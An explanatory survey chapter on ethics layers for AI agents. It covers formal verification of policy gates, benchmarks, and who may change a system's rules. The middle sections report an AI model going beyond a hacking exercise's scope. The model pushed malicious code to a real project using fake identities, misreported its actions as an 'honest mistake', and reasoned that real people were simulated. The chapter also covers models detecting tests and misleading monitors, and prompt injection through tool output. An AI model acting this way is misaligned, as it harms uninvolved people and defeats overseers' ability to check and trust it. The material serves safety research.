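Bremner and colleagues write that in an unpredictable world, nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing, only that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". But those reasons come from rules that people wrote, and the rules may be wrong.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home from their own work that could turn on the lights and start an evacuation. They gave people's safety a value of 10 and lit lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The home followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. When a fire broke out at night in their model, people needed light to find their way out. The lights were therefore a bad effect used as a means to safety, so the home ruled out the only course that would have saved anyone.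 By day, the same rules would have allowed an evacuation.

The program was applying the doctrine correctly, so a proof that it did so would have succeeded. Dennis and Fisher argue that asking the people affected to approve the rules would not be enough of a safeguard either, because many of them would have missed the problem. The developers themselves at first disagreed about how to fix it.

They therefore distinguish checking that a program follows its rules from checking that the rules are right. To check the rules themselves, people describe a situation and what should happen in it, and the checker tests whether the rules always produce that result. Testing "If there is a fire, the home evacuates, by day or night" would have exposed the fault. The ETHAN researchers checked an emergency landing this way and confirmed that, for every combination of available sites, the aircraft would land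 on a public road only if no empty field was available. This method helps only with situations that somebody thinks to describe.

The proofs also cover only the decision. ETHAN chooses a route, and separate control software has to fly it. In one of Bremner and colleagues' demonstrations, the robot misjudged how long its movements would take and reached the other robot from the side instead of meeting it head-on. It still stopped the other robot, but the proof had not guaranteed that. A proof about decisions also cannot correct a planner that fails to detect the people in a field.

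### Proving properties of a generated policy

Dennis and Fisher think that current methods may not be able to formally verify systems that learn all their behaviour from data. Researchers working on language-model agents have mostly verified the software around the model instead.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model turn a safety request into a short Python function that allows or blocks actions. A language model also writes the conditions that the function must meet, and a program called Nagini tries to prove

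$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p \;\{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

This means that if the conditions $C_{\text{pre}}$ hold before the function $p$ runs, the conditions $C_{\text{post}}$ hold afterwards. Suppose an agent may send emails only to company addresses. Then $p$ receives a list of recipients, and $C_{\text{post}}$ might be that $p$ returns "allow" only if every address belongs to the company.

The proof does not cover how the list is made. While the agent is working, a language model extracts the recipients from the agent's text. In an example from VeriGuard's instructions, the text contains one email address and one person's name, and the expected output includes an address for that person that does not appear in the text. If such a guess is wrong, the function may approve an address that the agent is not going to use. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the model can also write the wrong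 conditions, so the proof is meaningful only if the user checks them.

They tested VeriGuard on agents under several kinds of attack, such as malicious instructions hidden in the output of a tool. Neither VeriGuard nor a plain language-model checker let any attack succeed, but they differed in how many of the agents' original tasks still got done:

| Agent's model | No attack, no guardrail | Under attack, plain checker | Under attack, VeriGuard |
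|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard's advantage was in completed tasks, and it is unclear how much of this came from formal verification. When the researchers added its components one at a time, successful attacks had already fallen to zero before they added formal verification. On the web tasks that GuardAgent's developers had used, VeriGuard gave the correct verdict in 95% to 97% of cases, and 5% to 9% of its refusals were wrong. A verified function can still give wrong answers if its conditions or inputs are wrong.

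### Proving properties of the gate

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, verified the gate that decides whether a tool call may go ahead. They wrote both the gate and its policies in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions, and the gate follows the formula

$$\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p} p \;\land\; \bigwedge_{r} r \;\land\; \bigwedge_{f} \neg f \;\land\; \text{no errors}$$

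The gate allows a call only if at least one permit applies, every relevant requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no necessary information is missing or malformed. Like Arkin's governor, it blocks an action unless some rule supports it. Sankar and colleagues proved that, for any policy and situation, the gate allows a call only if the call satisfies the policy's formal meaning.

The theorem assumes that the gate's information matches the real state of the system and that every call that matters passes through the gate. To support the first assumption, the gate takes its facts from the shop's own records and ignores claims in the conversation. In one example, a hidden instruction tells an agent to charge an exchange to an attacker's gift card. The gate blocks the call because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange.

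Without the gate, agents in simulated customer service made at least 33 calls that violated the policy and changed a record, and with it they made none. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 68.9%, or to 70.9% when the agent also learned which rule it had broken. In a second test, the agents had permission to read records but not to change them, and their success on harmless tasks fell much further, from 53.1% to 12.5%. This drop was mainly due to the very strict policy, since success did not change in the one area where the tasks required no changes to records.

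The same experiments give a rough measure of what the formal policy left out. Sankar and colleagues had translated only the parts of the written policy that a gate on tool calls could enforce. A language model then judged the agents' actions against the original text. It found violations in 9.7% of conversations without the gate and 5.6% with it, even though no call made with the gate had broken the formal policy. Some of the violations found with the gate may be the judge's mistakes, but others probably reflect a specification gap.

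A gate need not reduce the number of tasks an agent completes if the agent has a good plan. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a plan, and a verifier checks it before the agent calls any tool. For example, an airline might require its agent to check, before cancelling a booking, that the passenger has not already flown. If the plan omits this step, the verifier rejects it and the model tries again. A gate still checks every call, because the agent may depart from the plan and some plans pass only part of the verification. When the gate blocks a call, the agent can return to the plan to find another way to complete the task. On 207 tasks, the agents never violated the formal rules, and they completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best competing methods.

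### What the guarantees cover

None of these guarantees covers the language model. VeriGuard and *Tether* (2026) both prove properties of a written policy. *Tether* proves, for instance, that a policy never lets secret data reach the agent, however many steps the agent takes. It uses induction, showing that each step preserves the property, so it doesn't have to enumerate every state. LeanGuard's theorem also covers the gate, and Soteria adds checks on the plan. An agent behind any of these systems could still mislead a customer in a message that involves no tool call.

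For many purposes, a guarantee about the gate is the most useful kind. If the gate has the right rules and facts, then even without trusting the model, the shop can know it will never pay an unapproved refund. The guarantee also holds if the shop changes models, whereas test results for the old model may not apply to the new one.

However, the proof does not cover some of the most important judgements. *Agenra* (2026) describes another gate with a verified core. This gate can require a person to approve a call before it goes ahead. It checks that the approval exists and that the agent has not already used it, but it cannot check whether the reviewer read the call or was right to approve it.

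## Testing whether an ethics layer works

A proof can show that a program follows its rules, but testing whether its decisions are good requires comparing them with an outside standard. Builders of ethics layers often skipped this step. In 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues found that more than half of the works in their survey had no evaluation or only an informal one. The field also had no benchmarks, which are shared sets of test cases for comparing systems. In *Computational Machine Ethics* (2025), Zhong, Song and colleagues found that nearly half of the top-down works they examined had no evaluation.

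Builders who did test their systems often used a moral dilemma. Nallur calls these dilemmas "whetstones" and explains that builders counted an implementation as a success if the machine resolved one in a particular way. This is a weak test, because the builders usually know the dilemma when they write the program. The result can also go out of date quickly. Nallur points out that a typing error in the scoring code of Vanderelst and Winfield's robot could reverse its priorities while the program still ran, so the researchers would have to repeat their experiments after every change.

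Nallur also notes that nobody tested MedEthEx, the program that advises on refusals of treatment, with healthcare workers on a ward. Its advice depended on how a worker scored the patient's autonomy, so the most useful test would have been whether two nurses gave the same patient the same scores.

### Whose answer is right?

Suppose a care robot notices that an elderly man has stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets, and he asks it not to tell his daughter. To score the robot's decision, a tester needs a correct answer to compare it with.

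A tester could score the system against experts' judgments, but five ethicists might split three to two, and the score would then depend on which five the tester invited. Experts can disagree even about which ethical theory a system uses. Tolmeijer's team had two philosophers and a computer scientist identify the theory behind each system, and after several rounds of discussion the three still could not agree on four papers.

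A survey of the public would give a more stable answer, but it would measure what most people think, and people with ageing parents may be too ready to tell the daughter. Zhong and colleagues call a criterion normative if it concerns what a machine ought to do and descriptive if it concerns how people judge.

The law has the advantage of being written and public, and courts can settle disputes about it. It might well forbid the robot from disclosing medical information without consent. But it probably doesn't cover whether the robot should remind the man once more or five times more, and that may be most of what the robot has to decide. Formal proof would show only that the robot follows whichever rule its designers chose.

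Zhong and colleagues list computational efficiency as another criterion researchers have used. It is worth measuring, but a robot that quickly decided to betray the man's confidence would still score well on it.

### The moral Turing test

One way around the lack of correct answers is to compare the machine with a person. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser (2000) considered a version in which the conversation is about morality. Because this would reward eloquence, they also considered a comparative version, in which judges would read descriptions of what a human and a machine had done. The machine would pass if the judges did not pick it as the less moral one more often than the human. They worried that this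 standard might be too low, since people often behave badly.

The idea stayed popular, and Anderson and Anderson, for example, described GenEth's comparison with five ethicists as an "Ethical Turing Test". In *Against the moral Turing test*, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz (2016) argued that the field should drop the idea because any such test is based on imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges, or by giving acceptable answers based on poor reasoning that would fail in the next situation. And if the aim was to be indistinguishable from people, the test would give no credit for behaving better than they do. Arnold and Scheutz wanted designers to build transparent reasoning that people can verify and that reliably predicts what the system will do.

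Language models have since made the first two objections more pressing. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults pairs of moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. The participants rated the model's answers as better on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. They also identified the source more often than chance would predict, possibly because they found the model's answers better. GPT-4 therefore did well on the comparative test but failed the imitation test. Neither result helps much in deciding whether to let it act on its own, for example in running a pharmacy, because the participants saw only what it wrote.

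Verification also has limits, as the smart home that would not evacuate showed, and a large language model has no readable rules to verify. Arnold and Scheutz's objection still seems right, because a test should give some reason to expect good behaviour in the next case, and a convincing answer gives very little reason to expect it.

### Benchmarks for agents

The more useful benchmarks record what an agent does. Alexander Pan and colleagues (2023) described an early large one, MACHIAVELLI, in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* It consists of 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes. The agent chooses what its character does next and earns points for reaching goals, while labels on the scenes record harms such as lying, stealing and seeking power. Agents trained to earn points tended to do more of all three. But the games are fiction, so the result depends partly on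 how often their writers rewarded bad behaviour.

Later benchmarks give language-model agents realistic tools. AgentHarm, from 2024, contains 110 harmful tasks, such as committing fraud. It records whether the agent refuses and, if not, how much of the task it completes. Agent-SafetyBench, from the same year, covers 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments. None of the first 16 agents that Zhexin Zhang and colleagues tested on it behaved safely in more than 60% of cases.

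Another group of benchmarks tests compliance with a policy. In τ-bench (2024), an agent handles requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline under a written policy, and a program checks whether the final state of the database is the one it should be. Shunyu Yao and colleagues also measured how often an agent succeeds at the same task every time. If it succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding in all $k$ is

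$$p^k$$

An agent that is right 90% of the time would get all eight of eight attempts right only 43% of the time. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks. ST-WebAgentBench, which Ido Levy and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives credit for a completed web task only if the agent broke none of the policies that applied. Their three agents lost credit for more than a third of the tasks they completed under this rule.

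An accident prompted the newest tests, which come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI was using a hacking exercise to test Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to harm a target by tampering with software the target was expected to download, which is known as a supply-chain attack. The software's owners had nothing to do with the exercise. They did not accept the malicious code, and AISI has found no evidence of harm.

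To find out how common such behaviour is, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Each exercise began with a target the model was allowed to attack and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another model simulated the internet, so nothing the tested models did could reach anyone. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they used its written reasoning to find out why it had stopped.

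| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
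| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low. It reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs reached the context limit before they were due to end.

### Ethics, obedience or ability

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but their reasoning differed. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was out of bounds or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work, so GPT-5.5 might attack in an easier setting. AgentHarm likewise gives a lower harm score to an agent that attempts a fraud and fails than to one that succeeds.

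Ability can also make a model look better than it is. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) gave each model a single ability score based on its results on general tests, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed it. Many followed it closely, so a developer can report progress in safety on those benchmarks just by training a more capable model. They included tests of moral knowledge such as the ETHICS dataset, since recognising that an action is wrong depends partly on understanding the description. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, which measures what agents choose to do, did not follow ability closely.

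In AISI's scenarios, greater ability seems to have made some results worse. Mythos 5 attacked far more often than the earlier Opus 4.8, and among OpenAI's three models the newest had the highest attack rate and the oldest the lowest. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because more capable models overcame obstacles that had stopped the earlier ones. When benchmark scores rise or fall with ability, they are hard to interpret without knowing why.

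Compliance with a policy is a separate thing to test. When Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a task from a later version of τ-bench in which a distressed airline customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. The model's solution was to upgrade the ticket to another cabin, which the policy allowed, so that the customer could then change the flight. The benchmark expects the agent to refuse, so it recorded a failure. Some people would call the solution kind, and an airline might call it a loophole. The score can't show which view is right because it records only whether the agent did what the task's writers expected.

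AISI's scenarios come closer to measuring ethics, because staying within the limits of the exercise also protects a stranger from harm, but they cover only hacking. Different tests can therefore give very different impressions of the same model. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Mythos 5 rated the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and reported the best result so far on an outside benchmark for resisting hidden malicious instructions. It also warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, but a reader told that the two models were "roughly comparable" would not have expected figures as far apart as 60% and 8%.

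### When harm is rare

Most of a checker's alarms can be false when harmful actions are rare, as the robot-arm governor's error rates showed. This problem tends not to appear in benchmarks because they usually contain many harmful cases.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a checker catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, the results would be:

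| | Stopped | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless actions | 999 | 98,901 |

Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 (about 9%) are correct. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, 99% of the same checker's alarms would be correct. Both figures are accurate, but only the first is much use to someone who has to respond to the alarms.

Agents also take many actions in a row. If a task consists of 100 harmless actions and the checker's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false stop is

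$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

In practice, errors probably cluster. A checker that wrongly flags payroll files may stop one task twenty times and another not at all, so fewer tasks are interrupted than if the errors were spread evenly. In the extreme case, where it wrongly stops either every action in a task or none, only 1% of tasks would be interrupted. A benchmark that scores actions one at a time doesn't distinguish clustered errors from scattered ones, so testers need to count interrupted tasks as well as mistaken verdicts.

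If its errors are independent, a checker can wrongly stop only about one harmless action in 2,000 before false stops affect more than one in twenty tasks of about 100 actions. Most of the guardrails with published error rates in earlier comparisons do far worse.

Detection rates are also less reassuring when an agent keeps trying. If a checker has a 95% chance of catching each attempt at a harmful action, and its errors are independent, an agent that makes 14 attempts has about an even chance of getting at least one through.

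When harm is rare, good behaviour is also hard to demonstrate. If a model does harm in a proportion $r$ of runs, the chance that it does none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-r)^n$. For $r$ of one in 1,000, this falls to 5% only after about 3,000 runs. Opus 5.5's 300 runs without harm therefore rule out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. Even that overstates the evidence, because the runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios and so were not fully independent.

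### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

Most of the older tests evaluated judgements. GenEth compared its verdicts with those of ethicists, and Delphi labelled sentences. Such tests are useful for an agent only if it acts on its judgements, and AISI's study gives good evidence that it may not.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the July incident began with instructions that wrongly declared the intended route into the test network off limits. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods, failed, and noticed that a machine in the network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It concluded that the machine might download software from a particular project and submitted malicious code to that project. After an outside developer warned the maintainers, the model used a second false identity to vouch for the code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's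 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the model called the problems an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix them while trying to add the malicious code again.

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this incident in simulation. Agents on long tasks regularly summarize their work so far and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue its task from each version of the summary or asked it directly about the maintainer.

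After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting either preparing or carrying out a harmful action as continuing.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model in capital letters not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is worrying given such a plain instruction. But the prohibition stopped it in the other 22, whereas the sixteen facts from which it could have inferred that it should stop had no visible effect in the earlier test. This is modest evidence for writing norms down, and also for not relying on the agent alone to obey them.

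Six of the seven models in this comparison had the same gap between their answers and their actions. They often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The models' written reasoning offers a partial explanation. When the models attacked, they explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the person was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers now keep. Another was that the dates were in 2026, which was the actual year. The researchers identified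 15 types of invalid reason, and every one they observed favored the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, since they had no details of the training. They also relied heavily on what the models wrote about themselves, which may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

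Anthropic's own replays showed that timing mattered. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. In replays from the middle or late stages, the model stopped by itself 2% of the time, and 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggested a kind of "momentum" as the explanation and called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

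The two sets of results are fairly consistent. AISI made its additions after the attack had begun, when Anthropic's edits also had little effect. But Anthropic's successful early edit changed the model's reasoning, whereas AISI added facts to a summary, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to timing and how much to the form of the reminder.

### Models that recognise a test

Newer Anthropic models attacked much less in both Anthropic's and AISI's experiments. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were careful because they recognised they were being tested.

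Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish between a model suspecting that its surroundings are simulated and suspecting that its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, is being tested. A model that suspects a simulation may do things it would not do to real people, so the test may exaggerate the danger. The test may understate the danger if the model suspects an alignment test and behaves unusually well. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its tool calls were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs. The later Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked, mentioned one much more often.

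An agent's claim that it is in a simulation is poor evidence that it is in one. In July, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, and OpenAI reported such statements in 0.76% of its internal use of a model, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model said that nothing was real. This seems sensible, since a model that harms people whenever it wrongly believes they are simulated is dangerous, even if it would behave well when it knew they were real.

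The problem is growing. In a November 2026 forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collected Anthropic's figures for how often a model internally treated a situation as a test and let this influence a choice. This happened in 32% of test records for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how this changed its latest model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers cannot correct the test results even roughly.

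More realistic tests may help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) produced test runs that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real use. They found no confirmed sabotage, though some models often refused the work. Hacking exercises are harder to disguise, because real ones also take place in artificial networks.

### Testing the layer itself

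AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, both in the exercise where the July incident occurred and in its later simulations, so the 60% attack rate is an estimate of how much an ethics layer would have to stop. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's view that the safeguards on Fable 5, a generally available Anthropic model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately, which is plausible for an attack this blatant.

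Monitors that read an agent's reasoning look less reliable, because that reasoning can mislead them. Anthropic found that a monitor it uses to review records afterwards would probably have missed an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A gate that takes its facts from trusted records, as LeanGuard does, avoids this weakness.

AISI's results also suggest that a second copy of Mythos 5 might make a useful, inexpensive checker, because the model usually gave the right answer when someone asked it a separate question and gave it enough evidence. The checker would probably have to work from the facts and not from the agent's whole history, because Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its task went on. Neither organisation tested such a checker. The obvious next experiment is to put several kinds of layer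 around Mythos 5 in the same 100 scenarios and count both the attacks that get through and the legitimate tasks that each layer blocks.

Since 2020, the field has developed shared benchmarks and now relies somewhat less on builders to test their own systems. AISI, a government body, tests companies' models and has given the records of the incident to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, for further review. Researchers have made much less progress in agreeing on the right answer when a policy conflicts with a person's interests. Most benchmarks use cases with clear labels instead, so an ethics layer could do well on all of them without anyone knowing how it would handle the man who has stopped taking his tablets.

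## Who sets the rules and who can change them

If a father stops taking his tablets, whether his care robot should tell his daughter depends partly on who gets to decide. The father lives with the robot, his daughter may have paid for it, the manufacturer programmed it, and the law may protect his medical information. Any ethics layer needs someone with the right to write its rules and to revise them when they turn out to be wrong. It may also need someone who can suspend the rules in an emergency, though that person could misuse the power.

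### Keys, flags and a typed name

The 2009 governor from Arkin's group keeps its rules in two stores. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which apply to every mission, and short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current one. Two people must separately authorise any change to the laws of war, which is called "two-key" permission. Each rule also has a flag that marks it as active or inactive, and the governor ignores inactive rules. Commanders can use the flags to select rules for a mission, and operators' overrides use them too. If someone had switched off the prohibition on attacking cultural property, the attack on the soldiers at the funeral would have passed the first check, even though the rule would still have been in memory, unchanged.

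Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, added a responsibility advisor, a program that makes an operator accept responsibility before a mission begins. It works in five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and a server checks them.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
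3. The advisor shows each of the mission's obligations in plain English. The operator ticks a box to accept it, then sees news stories about similar cases.
4. The advisor shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those as well.
5. The operator types their name to take responsibility for the mission.

Operators review every obligation because, in this design, only an obligation can justify an attack. They are supposed to know the prohibitions from their training, so they see only changes to those.

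An experimenter tested the advisor by playing an inexperienced user in two scenarios. In the funeral scenario, the advisor showed both the obligation to fire on enemy targets and the prohibition on firing near cultural property. The other scenario came from footage of a helicopter crew that was told to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant rules both times, but Arkin and colleagues left for later experiments the question of whether reading them changes what operators do. A soldier who has to tick a long list of boxes might stop reading the rules.

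The advisor was partly a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that it would be unjust to hold a commander responsible for a war crime by a fully autonomous weapon. Arkin and colleagues thought that explicit acceptance of responsibility would solve this. Matthias had raised the related problem that operators cannot predict a machine that learns. Arkin and colleagues responded by allowing no learned changes to the rules during a mission and explaining any earlier changes beforehand. This seems a fair reply if the operator has read the rules and could foresee their effects. It is less convincing if the perception software fails to recognise a cemetery, because the typed name then identifies whom to blame but did not give that person any more control.

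### Overruling the governor

An operator can also overrule the governor during a mission. If $G$ means that the governor permits firing and $V$ means that the operator has switched on the override, the robot may fire when

$$G \oplus V$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The override therefore reverses the governor's decision, whatever that decision was.

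One person at a console can stop an attack without explaining why. Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must separately authorise an attack that the governor has blocked. The operator must read and tick off each prohibition the attack would violate, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, Arkin and colleagues would reserve the override for an "imminent catastrophe". They generally advise against it and suggest that it may be wiser to leave it out, so that the system can err only by holding fire.

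The formula can also turn an override meant to stop an attack into permission to fire. Suppose the operator overrides the governor to stop an attack on a convoy, and the convoy then parks beside a hospital. The governor now forbids the attack too, but if the override is still on, the formula permits it. The two-key check would prevent this only if the system repeated it whenever the governor's decision changed. A stop button that could only withdraw permission would be safer.

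### One changed line

Requiring two people to each use a key to change a robot's rules protects against one reckless person, but not if both want to misuse the robot. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed that they would have to change very little to do so.

They imagined a robot helping someone play a shell game against a swindler, using X-ray vision to see which cup hides the ball. In the laboratory, one Nao robot played the human and another played the assistant, which ran a version of the ethical layer from the Nao experiments on orders and danger. Two marked spots on the floor stood for the cups. Only the assistant knew which spot was correct, and the human set off towards one of them.

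About once a second, the assistant evaluated five actions: doing nothing, walking to either spot, or pointing to either spot. It inferred the human's destination from her direction and assumed she would go wherever it pointed. The safety formula from the earlier Nao experiments now scored both robots by their predicted distance from the wrong spot, from 0.08 on the spot itself to over 0.99 beyond 75 centimetres.

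With $q_h$ for the human's score and $q_e$ for the assistant's own, one line of code decided which of these counted:

| Version | Score for an action | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | $q_h$ | Pointed to the correct spot if the human was going to the wrong one, and otherwise did nothing |
| Egoistic | $q_e$ | Walked to the correct spot itself, even if it got in the human's way |
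| Aggressive | $-q_h$ | Pointed to the wrong spot if the human was going to the correct one, and otherwise did nothing |

Suppose the human is walking to the correct spot. Doing nothing will leave her with a score of about 1, and pointing to the wrong spot will leave her with 0.08, so the ethical version does nothing. The minus sign turns these scores into −1 and −0.08, so the aggressive version points to the wrong spot. The human then changes course and loses, and the assistant gains nothing. Both versions make the same predictions, so an assistant that predicts people's behavior more accurately can also do more harm once the minus sign is added.

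Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that preventing such misuse is beyond engineering and requires legislation. In a later version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), they went further and doubted whether anyone should build ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. They worried about dishonest manufacturers, citing Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions, and about users or support engineers who choose bad settings. They considered hackers the most serious risk. Any car can be hacked, but they argued that explicit ethics makes a robot "uniquely vulnerable" because it concentrates the robot's behaviour in a few rules.

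### What safeguards can still do

Keeping the ethics in a few lines also makes them easier to protect. An inspector can compare the scoring line with an approved copy and spot an added minus sign, whereas an equivalent change in a large neural network would be harder to find. The danger of such a change depends on what the layer does. The Nao's layer chooses actions, so reversing its scores makes the robot seek out harm. Reversing a veto layer may do little more than stop useful work, as happened with one agent when Zhao and colleagues reversed their gate's forecasts.

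Vanderelst and Winfield discuss several safeguards. Hard-coding the ethics stops users and support engineers from changing the settings, but it also makes bad rules harder to correct. Encryption makes the rules harder for outsiders to alter. A robot could also check its rules with a secure server before using them. In the 2016 version, a failed check disables the robot. In the 2018 version, the robot carries on without its ethical rules, so an attacker who could not forge new rules might remove the old ones by cutting the connection. Disabling the robot is safer in a shell game, but a disabled robot would be little help to someone walking towards a hole.

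None of this would stop a dishonest manufacturer, who would control the server and hold the encryption keys. Vanderelst and Winfield are right about that, but their conclusion understates what engineers can contribute. A system can require two people for every change, record who made it, and send the record to someone outside the company, much as Arkin's design reports overrides. A law against tampering would be hard to enforce without such records. Their 2018 doubts about ethical cars also seem too strong, since a car without explicit ethics would still need protection from hackers and make choices that affect people's safety.

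### Whose norms should a smart home follow?

Honest people may also disagree about the rules. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposed a way to combine the norms of several stakeholders. The stakeholders write their norms down in advance, because a device cannot consult them every time it has to make a decision. Each norm comes with the values it promotes.

Their example is a smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The written norms and the teenager's objection produce four arguments:

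- **The parents:** smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, parents should hear about bad behaviour, and once they know, the house should not call the police.
- **The law:** a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, and the police should hear about it.
- **The manufacturer:** the company wants to do good to its customers, so it should not report them unless the law requires it.
- **The teenager:** if the marijuana is for medical use, smoking it does not count as illegal.

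The house has observed that the use is recreational, which defeats the teenager's argument. The law's argument still conflicts with those of the parents and the manufacturer. This leaves two sets of arguments, one for calling the police and one against. Each is consistent and includes a counterargument to every objection.

To choose between them, the house compares the values behind each set. Liao and colleagues assume an order of importance with legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. Under what they call the democratic principle, a set of values $V_1$ ranks at least as high as $V_2$ if

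$$\text{for every } v \in V_2 \text{ there is some } v' \in V_1 \text{ with } v' \geq v$$

The law's argument promotes legality, which ranks at least as high as any value the opposing arguments promote, so the house calls the police. It can explain the decision by showing which arguments it accepted and what defeated the others.

When all the values are in a single order, the democratic principle compares only the most important value on each side. Despite its name, it does not count votes, so two stakeholders can lose to one. If responsibility ranked above legality, the same arguments would leave the matter to the parents. Liao and colleagues also consider an "elitist" principle, which in this case compares the least important values. Both sides include health, which ranks last, so they tie.

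Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) developed the design further in *The Jiminy Advisor*. Their Jiminy first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already settle the matter. If not, it combines their norms, since what one stakeholder knows may resolve a conflict between others. It ranks the stakeholders only if that fails, using rules that depend on the context. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes the same three steps and adds that argumentation may make decisions easier to explain.

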